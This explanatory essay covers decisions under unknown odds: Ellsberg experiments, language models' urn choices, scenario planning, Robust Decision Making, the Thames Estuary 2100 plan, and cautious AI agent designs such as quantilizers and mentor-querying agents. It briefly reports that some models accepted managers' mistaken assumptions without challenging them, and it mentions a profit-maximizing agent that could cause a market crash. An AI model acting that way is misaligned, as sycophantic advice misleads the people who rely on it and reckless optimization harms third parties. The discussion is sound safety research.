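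This design contains a version of Ellsberg's problem. Suppose a person buys more of the account with known odds than of a cheaper account with unknown odds. With a single set of probabilities, this makes sense only if the cheaper account has less than a one-in-three chance of paying out. If the two accounts with unknown odds swap prices and the person does the same again, the other account must also have less than a one-in-three chance, which is impossible because the two chances must add up to two-thirds.

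For each person, the researchers calculated how much every budget would have to shrink before the choices stopped contradicting a theory. A score of 0.9 means each budget would have to shrink by a tenth, and a score of 1 means no contradictions. None of the 154 people fitted expected utility perfectly. Their scores were about the same as those of the people who knew all the odds, and the difference was not statistically significant.

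These results suggest that people depart from expected utility about as much when the odds are known as when they are unknown. People often read Ellsberg as showing instead that the theory works well in the first case and fails in the second. If a councillor's choices about sea walls violate the theory, the unknown odds may not be the reason, because the same councillor might also violate it when playing roulette, where the odds are known.

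The results still support Ellsberg in another way. With unknown odds, 29 per cent of people scored above 0.9 for fit with expected utility, while 68 per cent did for the broader class of theories that allow several sets of probabilities. Because a more flexible class is bound to fit better, the researchers also simulated people who made random mistakes. Allowing several sets of probabilities improved the fit more for the real choices than for the simulated ones, which suggests that people were reacting to ambiguity. With known odds, alternatives to expected utility improved the fit only modestly for most people.

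People also differed greatly. One participant almost always bought equal amounts of the two uncertain accounts, which removes the ambiguity, while another put nearly everything into whichever account was cheapest. A rule that weighs the better and worse uncertain outcomes differently fitted 43 per cent of people best, a looser theory with a single set of probabilities fitted 45 per cent best, and the two tied for the rest. The typical person was only slightly averse to ambiguity.

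How researchers pay participants may affect measured ambiguity aversion. Most experiments pay for one question chosen at random, which lets people hedge by betting on different colours in different questions. Dembo and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which this method roughly halved the measured aversion. They think the method matters less in their own data, because hedging across 50 changing budgets is hard.

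### Language models and Ellsberg's urns

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested open models from three families on a version of the problem: Llama 3.1, from 2024, and Qwen3 and Olmo 3, from 2025. One urn held 25 red and 25 black balls, and the other held 50 balls in an unknown mixture. Drawing a red ball won. Most of the models chose the known urn almost every time, a rate the researchers consider far above what is typical for people. One version of Olmo 3 seemed neutral between the urns, but it was mostly choosing by the order of the options.

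A model that chooses the known urn in nearly every trial does not necessarily prefer it more strongly than people do. The 52 per cent figure for Americans is the share of people who chose the known box, whereas a model's figure is how often that one model made the same choice, and it may have only a slight preference that it applies consistently. The sample prompt also did not offer "indifferent" as an answer, so a model that rated the urns equally but always broke the tie in favour of the known urn would get the same result. And because only red won, a model that expected few red balls in the unknown urn could choose the known one without contradicting itself. To measure the strength of the preference, researchers could remove red balls from the known urn until the model switched, then repeat the test with black as the winning colour.

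When the smallest Qwen3 model reasoned in writing about bets with known odds, it nearly always chose the option with the higher expected value, so general caution about gambling doesn't seem to explain the result.

Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, proposes a way to measure how closely a model's choices follow expected utility:

chance of choosing A = e^(s × EU(A)) / sum of e^(s × EU) over all the options

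The number s is the model's sensitivity. When s is 0, the model chooses at random, and when s is large, it almost always picks the best option. If one of two options is better by 0.2 on a utility scale from 0 to 1, the model chooses it 73 per cent of the time when s is 5 and 98 per cent of the time when s is 20.

Helzner tried the method on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, using tasks about insurance claims and Ellsberg-style urns. He varied temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. Sensitivity changed with temperature in a structured way in two of the four combinations of model and task, but the data did not support an effect in the other two. The method assumes that the model has a single set of probabilities, so it cannot test for ambiguity aversion. It also provides little information about those probabilities, because different beliefs and utilities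 can lead to nearly the same choices.

### Biases copied from descriptions of people

A model might choose the urn with known odds because it has learned from text that people do. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) tested this kind of copying in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, using two 2024 models, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B. They told the models that people preferred 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas, where Tenits and Tanas are invented currencies of equal value. The models then tended to favour Tenits, though less often when this meant giving up more money.

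In a second study, the models read a prompt in which people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. People could have made that choice just because 12 is more than 11, so it isn't evidence that they like Tenits, but the models still favoured the currency people had chosen.

The researchers also gave the models scientific papers on loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. One paper estimated that people give losses 1.96 times the weight of gains, another 1.31 times and a third 1.07 times. The higher the estimate, the more loss-averse the models' own choices were, even though the papers described loss aversion as a bias. But the prompt told the models to use only the information provided, which may have encouraged them to imitate what the papers described.

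These studies show that models copy text in their prompts, which isn't direct evidence about what they learned in training. The studies also didn't include Ellsberg's urns. Researchers could give a model an invented report that people prefer the urn with unknown odds and see whether the model's choice changes.

Larger models can answer more like people on questions about preferences and less like people on questions about beliefs. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models questions that psychologists had designed to reveal human biases. Claude 3 Opus, from 2024, gave the typical human answer to four of the six questions about preferences, while the older Claude 2 gave it to one. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered all ten questions about beliefs, such as how to judge a probability, while the older Gemini 1.0 Pro correctly answered only two. Telling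 models to act as rational investors who follow expected utility made their answers modestly more rational. Bini and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback teaches models human preferences, while more data and computing power improve their statistical reasoning, but they did not test either explanation.

### Unclear instructions and mistaken managers

Managers who ask a model for advice often leave out other information besides the odds. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu, 2026) uses "ambiguity" for instructions that are vague, incomplete or contradictory. The study gave 30 business problems to four models from 2025: Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek 3.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. When people clarified the unclear parts, the advice improved for every level of decision, from daily operations to long-term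 strategy. It improved most in keeping to the manager's constraints, such as budget limits, which a model can't follow if nobody mentions them.

The researchers also gave the models instructions based on mistaken assumptions, which some models challenged and others accepted. For example, if a council tells a model that the sea will certainly rise slowly and asks which wall to build, a model that accepts this will recommend the low wall without mentioning how much the town could lose.

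These four models were not tested on Ellsberg's urn problem. The urn results come from models released in 2025 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

### From a lottery answer to an agent's actions

A model's choice between two urns described to it may not predict what it will do as an agent, because an agent can often try an option and see what happens. In *Sampling Experience Reverses Preferences for Ambiguity*, Ert and Trautmann (2014) found that people's usual attitudes to ambiguity reversed when they could sample outcomes from the uncertain option before deciding.

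A model's lottery answers can also shift with its instructions. When Tak and colleagues told the smallest Qwen3 model to act sad, it chose the urn with known odds slightly more often. It chose that urn less often when they instead altered its internal activity to represent sadness. An agent's instructions could affect its choices, so results from a test with a neutral prompt may not apply to that agent.

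A direct test would compare a model's answers about lotteries with its actions. Suppose a model values an unknown chance that it estimates at 90 per cent the same as a known 71 per cent chance, as Americans did on average. It is then put in control of the town's sluice gate and must choose between two motors. The old motor has a long record of starting on 80 per cent of attempts. The new one has no record, but its design suggests about 90 per cent. If the model treats the motors as it treated the lotteries, it will use the old motor unless that motor's record falls below about 71 per cent.

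One agent choosing the old motor would prove little. Researchers would need to test many models on many tasks, and check whether a model's answers to lottery questions predict its switching point better than its general ability does. The agent should also be allowed to test the new motor. Spending more on a test than its result could be worth would be a sign of ambiguity aversion. Testing alone would not be, since an agent maximising expected utility also has reason to gather useful information.

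Researchers could also alter a model's internal activity until its lottery answers changed, then see whether its choice of motor changed in the same direction. If the choice did not, the lottery question would be a poor way to predict how that model handles unknown odds.

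## Testing plans against many futures and revising them

A council that can't agree on how likely a fast rise in sea level is can still ask which futures would make each proposed sea wall a mistake, and whether another plan would avoid that mistake. In scenario planning, people write a few contrasting stories about the future and discuss how their plans would do in each. In Robust Decision Making, which researchers at RAND developed around 2000, a computer tests each plan in hundreds or thousands of futures.

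### Writing scenarios by hand

Herman Kahn, who studied nuclear war at RAND in the 1950s, helped make scenarios a planning tool. He and Anthony Wiener defined a scenario as an imagined sequence of events that draws attention to causes and decision points (cited in Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, *Polyscene*, 2026).

In a typical workshop, a group of experts lists the forces that could shape the future and picks the two it considers most uncertain. Combining two versions of each force gives four themes, one for each story. The town might choose the speed of sea-level rise and whether its population grows or shrinks. One story would then combine a fast rise with a shrinking population, leaving fewer taxpayers to pay for raising the wall. The group doesn't rank the stories by likelihood. The stories should differ in structure, not just in degree, and each should be possible, consistent, relevant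 to the decision and challenging to what the council expects.

The oil company Shell made scenario planning famous. In the early 1970s its planners wrote scenarios, including one in which oil-producing countries restricted supply and one in which no crisis occurred. When an embargo came in 1973, Shell's managers had already thought through that kind of disruption. By 1981, 38 per cent of the 1,000 largest American companies reported using scenarios (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014, *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*). MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* describes how a scenario about a deregulated global market persuaded managers at the delivery company UPS to buy a chain of more than 3,500 shops in 2001. People are more likely to retell cases like these than cases in which a scenario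 misled a company.

### What scenarios do to people's judgement

The few experiments on scenario planning have conflicting results. In 1993, Schoemaker reported that business students gave wider ranges for figures such as future profit margins after using scenarios, which suggests that they had become less confident. He thought scenarios might work by using one bias to offset another. A detailed story seems more likely than it is, which could lead an overconfident planner to take an unwelcome future seriously. But in 1996, Kuhn and Sniezek found that psychology students who used scenarios became more confident in their forecasts than a comparison group.

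Phadnis and colleagues tested professionals instead, in three workshops that looked 30 years ahead at American transport investments. At a seaport, experts judged 15 possible investments before and after discussing several scenarios. About 70 per cent of their 285 judgements changed, but their average confidence rose only from 81.1 to 81.4 per cent.

Working with a single scenario changed people's views in a more predictable way. When the port's experts changed their minds about an investment, 63 per cent of the changes were in its favour if it was useful in their scenario, and 69 per cent were against it if it was wasteful there. The experts themselves had voted in groups on which investments counted as useful, so some of this agreement was built into the test. Experts who had been certain beforehand changed their minds about half as often as the rest. A council that reads only a story about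 a fast rise will probably become keener on the high wall.

Considering several scenarios may also make people favour flexible plans. Phadnis and colleagues asked 27 experts at a federal agency to choose between strategies that ranged from committing to specific projects to setting money aside for later. The share of recommendations that favoured specific projects fell from 65 to 50 per cent after a day-long scenario workshop. But the researchers had no control group, and they indicated in the questionnaire which strategies were more flexible. A day's discussion without scenarios might have had the same effect. One field study linked scenario planning to faster growth and higher profits, but successful firms may be more likely to use scenario planning in the first place.

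### Robust Decision Making step by step

Four stories cover very few of the ways in which uncertain factors can combine. *Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines* (2026) lists this as a criticism of scenario analysis, along with its neglect of effects that compound. Robust Decision Making covers more combinations by using a simulation model. For the town, it would work roughly as follows:

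1. Councillors, residents and engineers list their goals, the walls they could build and the things they are unsure about. Analysts build a model that connects them.
2. The analysts choose many combinations of the uncertain inputs, such as the rate of sea-level rise, the height of storm surges and the price of concrete. Each combination is one future.
3. The computer simulates every wall in every future and calculates its regret there.
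4. The analysts search the results for the conditions in which a wall fails, either because its regret exceeds a limit or because it misses a fixed target.
5. The council uses those conditions to improve the plan, and the analysts test the new version.

In conventional analysis, people first agree on probabilities and then work out the best plan. Here the council starts with the plans and finds out what each one depends on. Councillors who disagree about the probabilities may still agree on a wall if it fails only in futures that none of them takes seriously.

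Each run shows only what would follow if its assumptions were true, so the method can use a model that is too unreliable for forecasting. But every run uses the same model, so if the model leaves out how a high wall deflects waves onto the next beach, 10,000 runs will leave it out too.

### Carbon taxes and technology subsidies

David Robalino and Robert Lempert used an early version of the method in 2000 to study whether governments should subsidise low-carbon technology as well as taxing carbon. Mogensen and Thorstad use this study to illustrate the method. Robalino and Lempert's model simulated many producers, each choosing between energy sources with high, medium or low emissions. The producers didn't know exactly how well a new technology would work, but could learn by trying it or by asking others who had. The technology's price might also fall as more producers adopted it.

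The model had 30 uncertain inputs. Robalino and Lempert used published research to set a plausible range for each, and required every combination to reproduce the economic record since 1950. A search program then looked for combinations that were as different from one another as possible, and found 1,611. Their projected emissions for the middle of this century differed by up to a factor of ten, so a model's fit to history is little help in judging which of its futures to expect.

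The researchers compared a tax, a subsidy, both together and neither. The tax and the subsidy could each change as events unfolded. The tax rose every year but dropped back to its starting level in a recession. The subsidy ended once the technology's market share was high enough, or if it had not reached a minimum level in time.

The tax alone and the combination of tax and subsidies consistently did better than either doing nothing or relying on subsidies alone. The tax alone did best when climate damage was small and new technology spread easily without help, and the combination did best in most other conditions. The combination had only small regret where the tax alone was better, while the tax alone had large regret where the combination was better.

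Robalino and Lempert also worked out which policy had the higher expected value for different probabilities of severe climate damage and of obstacles to the spread of technology. The combination did better when both probabilities were moderate or large, so two politicians who disagreed about the exact probabilities could still support the same policy.

To keep the comparison manageable, the researchers varied the five inputs that mattered most and held the others at their averages. They then had a program search the remaining inputs for a future that would overturn their conclusion. It found none, though such a search can miss one.

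### Finding the futures in which a plan fails

Later researchers automated the fourth step and called it scenario discovery. Suppose analysts test the low wall in 1,000 futures and it fails in 200. A list of 200 failures wouldn't help a council, so an algorithm searches for a short description that fits most of the failures but few of the successes.

One common algorithm starts with a region that contains all 1,000 futures. It cuts a thin slice off one edge, such as the futures with the slowest sea-level rise, choosing the slice that leaves the highest share of failures in what remains. It repeats this until the region is small. The analysts then choose a stopping point using two measures:

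coverage = failures inside the region / all failures

density = failures inside the region / all futures inside the region

The table gives illustrative results for the low wall.

| Conditions | Futures inside | Failures inside | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea rises more than 8 mm a year | 320 | 190 | 95% | 59% |
| The same, and storm surges grow by more than 10% | 180 | 150 | 75% | 83% |
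| The same, and the ground sinks more than 2 mm a year | 90 | 84 | 42% | 93% |

The first description covers nearly every future in which the wall fails, but also many in which it works. The wall fails in almost all the futures that fit the last description, but more than half of the failures fall outside it. The second might be the most useful, because it is still short and the council can learn from it to watch storm surges as well as the sea level.

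The density depends on which futures the analysts chose to run, so a density of 83 per cent does not mean that the wall has an 83 per cent chance of failing under those conditions. If they had included more futures with surges just above the 10 per cent limit, where the wall might survive, the density would be lower for the same coast.

### Signposts, triggers and the Thames

Once the council knows what would make a plan fail, it can watch for those conditions and decide in advance how to respond. An adaptive pathway is a planned sequence of measures in which later steps depend on what happens. The planners monitor a signpost, such as the average sea level, and start preparing the next measure when it reaches a reading called the trigger. The switching point is the point at which the current measure stops being good enough.

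The trigger has to come well before the switching point because construction takes time:

trigger level = level at which the wall fails − (rate of rise × years needed to act)

If the low wall is adequate only up to 50 cm of sea-level rise, and the town needs 15 years to plan, fund and build a higher one, the trigger is 35 cm when the sea is rising by 1 cm a year. If the rate doubles, the trigger falls to 20 cm. A council that still waited for 35 cm would have only seven and a half years to get the higher wall built.

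London's plan for tidal flooding works this way. The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, published the first version in 2012. Its *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021) describes possible pathways and a framework for switching between them as climate projections change. The pathways can cope with more than four metres of sea-level rise, according to the London Climate Change Partnership (2021), and all of them involve upgrading or replacing the Thames Barrier, the movable gates that protect the city from storm tides. The options for late this century include improving the barrier, adding places to store floodwater, building a new barrier, and building one with locks to let boats through as closures become more frequent.

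The planners monitor ten indicators. The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016) explains that one of them, sea level, helps them judge when to raise the defences and when to build a new barrier. They review the indicators every five years and update the plan at least every ten years. The review published in 2021 found that sea-level rise in the estuary had accelerated in recent decades and that defences were deteriorating faster, according to the agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*.

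The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* then moved the deadline for choosing the barrier's future from 2050 to 2040. It also brought the deadline for adapting defences upstream of the barrier forward by 15 years, to 2050, and kept all the options for replacing the barrier open. Monitoring therefore led to a revised plan, but the agency will face a harder test when it has to choose and pay for one of the options.

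### When a monitored wall is worth building

The town could copy this approach by building a low wall, keeping the land behind it clear and monitoring the sea level. If the measurements showed a fast rise, the council would raise the wall. Suppose the monitoring and the land cost 5 million.

| | Slow rise | Middle rise | Fast rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low wall | 100 | 60 | −80 |
| High wall | 40 | 50 | 45 |
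| Staged wall | 70 | 55 | 20 |
| Monitored low wall, warning read in time | 95 | 55 | 30 |
| Monitored low wall, warning missed | 95 | 55 | −85 |

Let m be the chance that the town misses the warning when the rise is fast. If a fast rise has a 25 per cent chance and the other two are equally likely, the monitored wall's expected benefit is:

0.375 × 95 + 0.375 × 55 + 0.25 × [30 × (1 − m) − 85 × m] = 63.75 − 28.75m

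The staged wall is worth about 51.9 million, so the monitored wall beats it unless the town misses the warning more than about 41 per cent of the time. If the chance of a fast rise increases to 40 per cent, that limit falls to 25 per cent. If the chance is only 10 per cent, the monitored wall beats the staged one however often the town misses warnings, but the ordinary low wall beats both if the town would miss more than about 57 per cent of them.

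A missed warning includes one that the council reads correctly but doesn't act on. A future council may have no money, or may have allowed houses on the land it needs, so good tide gauges are not enough to make m small. The council that builds the first wall could set up a fund and protect the land by law at the same time.

False alarms also reduce the value of monitoring. If the chance of a fast rise is 25 per cent and the town would miss 20 per cent of warnings, the monitored wall is worth 58 million. If the town also raised the wall unnecessarily in 20 per cent of slow and middle futures, at a cost of 40 million each time, the expected benefit would fall by 6 million, which is nearly all of the monitored wall's lead over the staged wall. Setting the trigger lower would catch more fast rises but cause more false alarms, because some year-to-year changes in sea level are temporary.

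### Whether counting futures brings probabilities back

Nobody can yet observe how decisions made with Robust Decision Making turn out over many decades. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that the existing tests measure how people use and perceive the tools. A robust option is one that does acceptably well across a wide range of plausible futures, and the case for choosing it therefore rests largely on argument.

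Their first challenge concerns how to measure that range. Analysts who favour the plan that succeeds in the most futures give every future the same weight, which looks very much like giving each the same probability. Jonathan Rosenhead and two colleagues acknowledged in 1972 that their measure of robustness was equivalent to expected utility with equal probabilities, when acceptable results count as 1 and all others as 0. Yet people turn to robustness because they think the evidence does not support such probabilities.

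The same difficulty arises if the council tests its plans against a set of priors. Suppose it wants an expected benefit of at least 50 million, and its scientists put the chance of a fast rise between 10 and 40 per cent. The staged wall meets the target if the chance is below about 29 per cent, which covers 65 per cent of the range. But if the council measures the same range in odds, the wall meets the target over only 55 per cent of it. The council has to choose a scale before it can say that a plan succeeds on "most" of the probabilities, and that choice gives some probabilities more weight than others.

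If those weights are probabilities, averaging with them gives a single chance of a fast rise, and the council thought the evidence could not support such a number.

Mogensen and Thorstad offer a possible reply. Weights are probabilities only if exactly one of the possibilities they apply to is true. On one view of imprecise evidence, no single figure in the scientists' range is correct, because the whole range is the right response to what they know. The weights would then measure how much of the range supports a plan, rather than how likely anything is.

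They are not sure that this reply succeeds. Researchers in the field often call probabilities "unknown", which suggests that a correct one exists. Analysts more commonly count futures than probability distributions, and the reply also fails in that case because exactly one future will happen.

### Why settle for good enough

The second challenge is to explain why a plan should be satisfactory across many futures rather than the best in as many as possible. Herbert Simon, who introduced satisficing, had in mind people who examine options one at a time and stop at the first that is good enough. Stopping early saves effort, but that is a weak reason to satisfice when a computer has already compared all the plans.

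Mogensen and Thorstad find a better reason in voting theory. They treat each probability distribution in the set as a voter. Choosing the plan that is best under the most distributions is then like holding an election in which each voter picks one candidate, so similar candidates can split the vote. Suppose a carbon tax with a subsidy is best under 60 per cent of the distributions and a tax alone is best under the other 40 per cent. If someone splits the first policy into versions with a generous and a modest subsidy, each may be best under only 30 per cent, and the tax alone wins.

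Robust satisficing resembles approval voting, in which each voter can support every acceptable candidate. Two versions of the same subsidy will be acceptable under mostly the same probability distributions, so dividing the policy doesn't hurt its chances of being chosen. This matters because planners can divide almost any policy into as many versions as they like.

The argument works only if the standard for "acceptable" is fixed. Robust Decision Making usually sets a limit on regret, but a policy's regret can change when someone adds an option, as it did with the storm barrier. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore recommend a fixed threshold, such as a minimum income per person. They add that regret is a poor way to identify a catastrophe. If the planet became uninhabitable and nothing could have prevented it, no policy would have any regret. Lempert and his colleagues defend regret by arguing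 that decision-makers don't want their choice to look foolish beside the alternatives.

A fixed threshold also discards information, because a plan that misses its target by a million counts the same as one that bankrupts the town. Mogensen and Thorstad concede that approval voting may not be the best system, since other voting methods need no threshold. The comparison with voting therefore gives the council a reason to prefer robust satisficing to counting how often a plan comes first, but not to every other rule.

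### Models, panels and scenarios built by AI

Building the simulation model is often the slowest part of the process, because analysts have to turn what residents and officials tell them into equations. Pei, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model could write a first version. They described two invented problems to ChatGPT 5.2 Instant, one about a town that pollutes a lake and one about a wind-power company bidding in an electricity market. For each problem, ChatGPT listed the parts, described the problem from two points of view, combined the two descriptions and wrote the simulation program.

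The researchers checked the descriptions against a list and ran tests on the code, repeating each case four times. The lake model needed between three and four rounds of correction on average. In one run, the program miscalculated the pollution level beyond which the lake could not recover, the figure that matters most to the decision. After corrections, its results matched those of a standard program for the lake problem, apart from random variation.

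That is a favourable test, because the researchers already knew the right answers and the lake problem is a public benchmark. The model did much worse with only a short description of the electricity market, identifying none of the eight deeply uncertain quantities until the researchers added detail. A town council would also start with a short description, but would have no finished model to compare the result with. Pei and colleagues recommend the method only for a first draft that experts then check.

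Language models can also replace the experts in a scenario workshop. In Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, one model, Gemini 3 Flash, played five experts discussing Germany's energy transition to 2050. They agreed on 15 factors, such as public acceptance and the role of hydrogen, each with three possible states. This gives more than 14 million combinations. To find the ones that made sense, the simulated experts scored how strongly each state of one factor encourages or discourages each state of another:

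support for a state = sum of the scores it receives from the current states of all the other factors

A combination is consistent if every factor is in the state with the most support. The researchers ran 10,000 simulations with random changes to the scores. Ten simulated stakeholders, including an industry representative and an environmentalist, then chose one path.

Readers can use the full transcripts, which run to more than 250,000 words, to trace how the panel reached each decision. But Ross and Ross did not compare the panel with human experts. All the participants were the same model, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement between people with different knowledge. The random changes to the scores test whether small errors would alter the results, but not whether the original scores were sensible. The panel's choice of a path to net-zero emissions isn't evidence for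 that path, because the panel was instructed to prefer one.

Other researchers use language models to simulate whole populations. *WhatIf* (2026) presents a tool for policy planners to explore such simulations, and notes that experts have often neglected earlier planning software because it did not suit how they reason.

Abdelwahed and colleagues compared scenarios from their system, Polyscene, with real events. Polyscene searches for every outcome that a chain of permitted events can produce, up to a set number of events, and does not use a language model. In the first test, they gave it the relationships between six countries as of 1 January 2021 and set the limit at five events. Its scenarios put five of the 15 possible pairs of countries at war, including all three pairs that went to war by the start of 2026. Five pairs picked at random would include all three about 2 per cent of the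 time. In a second test, on shipping routes, the scenarios included the blockage of the Suez Canal in March 2021 and the later diversion of ships from the Red Sea, but missed the factory stoppages that followed in January 2024.

The comparison with random guessing overstates the system's skill, because some of the countries were already hostile in 2021 and an informed person would not have guessed at random. After the wars had begun, Abdelwahed and colleagues also wrote the rules for what could happen, so hindsight may have influenced which countries and events they included. A stricter test would be to fix the rules now and compare the scenarios with what happens over the next five years.

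## How AI agents can act cautiously when their model may be wrong

The agent that controls the sluice gate may have one minute to choose an action, while a council can spend months testing its plans against thousands of simulated futures. The agent relies on a world model learned from recordings. If the model is wrong, searching for the best plan tends to lead the agent to actions whose results the model overrates. Researchers have therefore designed agents that allow for errors in their own models.

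### Chance in the world and ignorance in the model

The agent is uncertain about the gate partly because the gate may jam at random and partly because the agent may have seen it close only a few times. More recordings reduce only the second kind of uncertainty.

To estimate the ignorance, developers can train several models on the same recordings, starting each from different random values or giving each a different sample of the data. The models usually agree where recordings are plentiful and differ where they are scarce. Suppose three models put the chance that the gate will jam if the agent shuts it fast at 1, 5 and 30 per cent. For a yes-or-no event like this:

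p̄(1 − p̄) = average of p(1 − p) + average of (p − p̄)²

Here p is each model's probability and p̄ is their average, 12 per cent. The left side measures the total uncertainty. The first term on the right is the gate's randomness under the models, and the second is the models' disagreement. The figures are 0.1056 = 0.0891 + 0.0165. If all three models had given 12 per cent, the total would have been the same but the disagreement would have been zero. An agent that uses only the average can't tell these two cases apart.

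Agreement among the models does not prove that they are right. If the tide gauge read 20 cm too low in every recording, all three would learn the same error. Training ten more models on those recordings would make the agent's confidence seem better justified without correcting the error. A second gauge would help more because its readings could reveal the error.

### Planning for the worst model or the worst outcomes

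Suppose shutting the gate fast is worth 100 if it works and −100 if the gate jams. Shutting it slowly is always worth 70, because the gate never jams but some water gets in.

| | Jam chance 1% | Jam chance 5% | Jam chance 30% | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shut fast | 98 | 90 | 40 | 76 | 40 |
| Shut slowly | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

An agent that gives the three models equal weight shuts the gate fast. In a robust decision process, the agent instead chooses the policy π that does best under its least favourable model:

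choose π to maximise the lowest V(π, m) among the models m in the set

V(π, m) is the total reward that model m predicts for policy π. A policy's worst-case score is the lowest V(π, m) across the set of models, and the agent follows the maximin rule by choosing the policy with the highest worst-case score. This leads it to shut the gate slowly. If the true model is in the set, the policy's real expected reward can't be lower than its worst-case score.

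The guarantee fails if the set leaves out the true model. Without the 30 per cent model, the worst score for shutting the gate fast would be 90, and the agent would shut it fast. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) points out that earlier work on robust planning assumed the agent already knew roughly how likely every transition was. To learn this, an agent would have to visit every state, including the failures it is supposed to avoid. A larger set of models makes the agent safer but reduces its reward, and the paper cites experiments from 2003 in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

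Another approach is to concentrate on the worst outcomes under a single model. Conditional value at risk is the average result in the worst share of outcomes:

CVaR(a) = average result in the worst fraction a of outcomes

If the model gives a 5 per cent chance of a jam and a is 10 per cent, half of the worst tenth of outcomes are jams, worth −100, and the other half are ordinary closings, worth 100. Shutting the gate fast therefore scores 0, the average over that tenth, although the expected value of shutting it fast is 90. Shutting it slowly scores 70. If the model's probabilities are right, the score is how well the agent will do on average in its worst cases.

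The measure also gives some protection against a wrong model. With a at 10 per cent, the agent in effect plans for the worst set of probabilities in which no outcome is more than ten times as likely as the model predicts. But an agent whose model gives a jam a 1 per cent chance would still score the fast closing at 80 and choose it, even though its expected value is only 40 if the true chance is 30 per cent. And if the model gives a jam no chance at all, the measure doesn't protect against one, because ten times zero is still zero.

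### Subtracting a penalty where data are thin

Agents that learn only from recordings can't try an action to see what happens. Developers can make them more cautious by lowering the predicted reward of unfamiliar actions:

penalised reward = predicted reward − λ × u

Here u measures how little the agent knows about an action in its current situation, and λ sets the weight given to u. Developers can use the models' disagreement for u, or a simple count-based measure such as 1/√n, where n is the number of times the action appears in the recordings.

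Suppose the recordings contain 4 fast closings and 400 slow ones, the agent's model values a fast closing at 90 and a slow one at 70, and λ is 60. The penalties are 30 and 3, which reduce the values to 60 and 67, so the agent closes the gate slowly. With 100 fast closings, the penalty on them would fall to 6 and the agent would close the gate fast.

If the penalties are always at least as large as the loss that the model's errors could cause, the agent can expect to collect at least as much reward as its penalised model predicts. But it is hard to know whether the penalties are large enough. A penalty based on disagreement between models is too small when the models share an error, and one based on a count of past closings may be too small for a storm if the count includes 100 closings in calm weather. A penalty can also become permanent, because an agent that avoids fast closings records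 no new data about them.

### Asking a human

Caution can leave an agent with no acceptable action. If one plausible model predicts that moving the gate will break it and another predicts that leaving it open will flood the town, every choice has a terrible worst case. Cohen and Hutter's agent can hand such decisions to a mentor, who may be a person or a policy already known to be safe. At each step, it does the following:

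1. It ranks its world models by probability and keeps the most probable ones until they account for more than a share β of its total belief, such as 95 per cent.
2. It finds the policy with the best worst-case value among those models.
3. It draws one world model and one model of the mentor's behaviour at random, according to how probable it considers each, and calculates how well the mentor would do in that world.
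4. It lets the mentor choose if the mentor's value is higher than its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its own worst-case value is zero.

The agent therefore asks more often when its models disagree widely, because its worst case is then far below what the mentor might achieve. Cohen and Hutter prove that it eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its chance of asking falls towards zero. They also prove a limit on the chance that the agent, rather than the mentor, is ever the first to cause a given event:

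chance ≤ (1 − β) / (c × w)

Here w is the probability the agent initially gave to the true model of the world. The proof uses a second model, identical to the true one except that all reward stops forever once the event happens. No evidence can distinguish the two before the event, so the agent can't rule out the second model. If β is high enough, the agent keeps the second model among those it considers, so causing the event has a worst-case value of zero. c is the second model's initial probability divided by w.

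This works even if the designers never thought of the event, which no other method here guarantees. But the agent must be extremely cautious. If w is 1 per cent and c is one tenth, β must be 0.99999 to bring the limit down to 1 per cent. It would help if the mentor made all the decisions for a period first, because the agent would then start with more belief in the true model.

The agent's models must also include the true world, and the event must be simple enough for the models to detect. A set of models large enough to make this likely is far too large to compute with, so the agent is practical only in very simple settings. The theorem does not cover disasters that have already happened once, or show how long the agent will take to match the mentor.

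The agent can improve on its mentor's choices. In one example, the mentor picks heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, and heads earns twice as much reward as tails. However pessimistic the agent is, in the long run it picks heads more than half the time.

### Sampling from the better part of a trusted range

An agent can also limit how far it departs from what people do. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015) announced one such design, Jessica Taylor's quantilizer. Her abstract illustrates the problem with an agent that tries to maximize its stock market profits without regard for whether it causes a crash.

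A quantilizer starts with a trusted range of actions, such as the gate settings that trained operators choose at similar tides. It ranks them by predicted reward and picks one at random from the best share q, keeping the operators' relative frequencies. For any action:

chance that the quantilizer takes it ≤ chance that an operator takes it / q

Suppose operators cause a disaster once in 10,000 decisions, and q is one tenth. Out of 10,000 typical decisions, the agent picks at random from the 1,000 it ranks highest. Even if it wrongly ranks the disastrous decision among them, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking that decision. An agent that always took the top-ranked action might cause the disaster every time. The 1-in-1,000 limit doesn't depend on the ranking being accurate, so it holds even when the agent's world model is badly wrong.

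This approach depends on the operators being safe in the present conditions. If a storm is worse than any they have seen, their usual settings may all flood the town. Risks also build up over many decisions. If each decision has a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in 1,000 independent decisions is about 63 per cent, compared with about 10 per cent for the operators.

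Disasters that take several steps are harder to guard against. If a quantilizer chooses three steps separately, each from the best tenth of the actions operators might take, it can make a particular sequence 1,000 times as likely as it would be if the operators were acting. Developers can avoid this by having the quantilizer choose among whole plans, but they then need a range of plans they trust. In either case, the quantilizer gives up any excellent action that operators would never take.

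### Predicting harm and blocking risky acts

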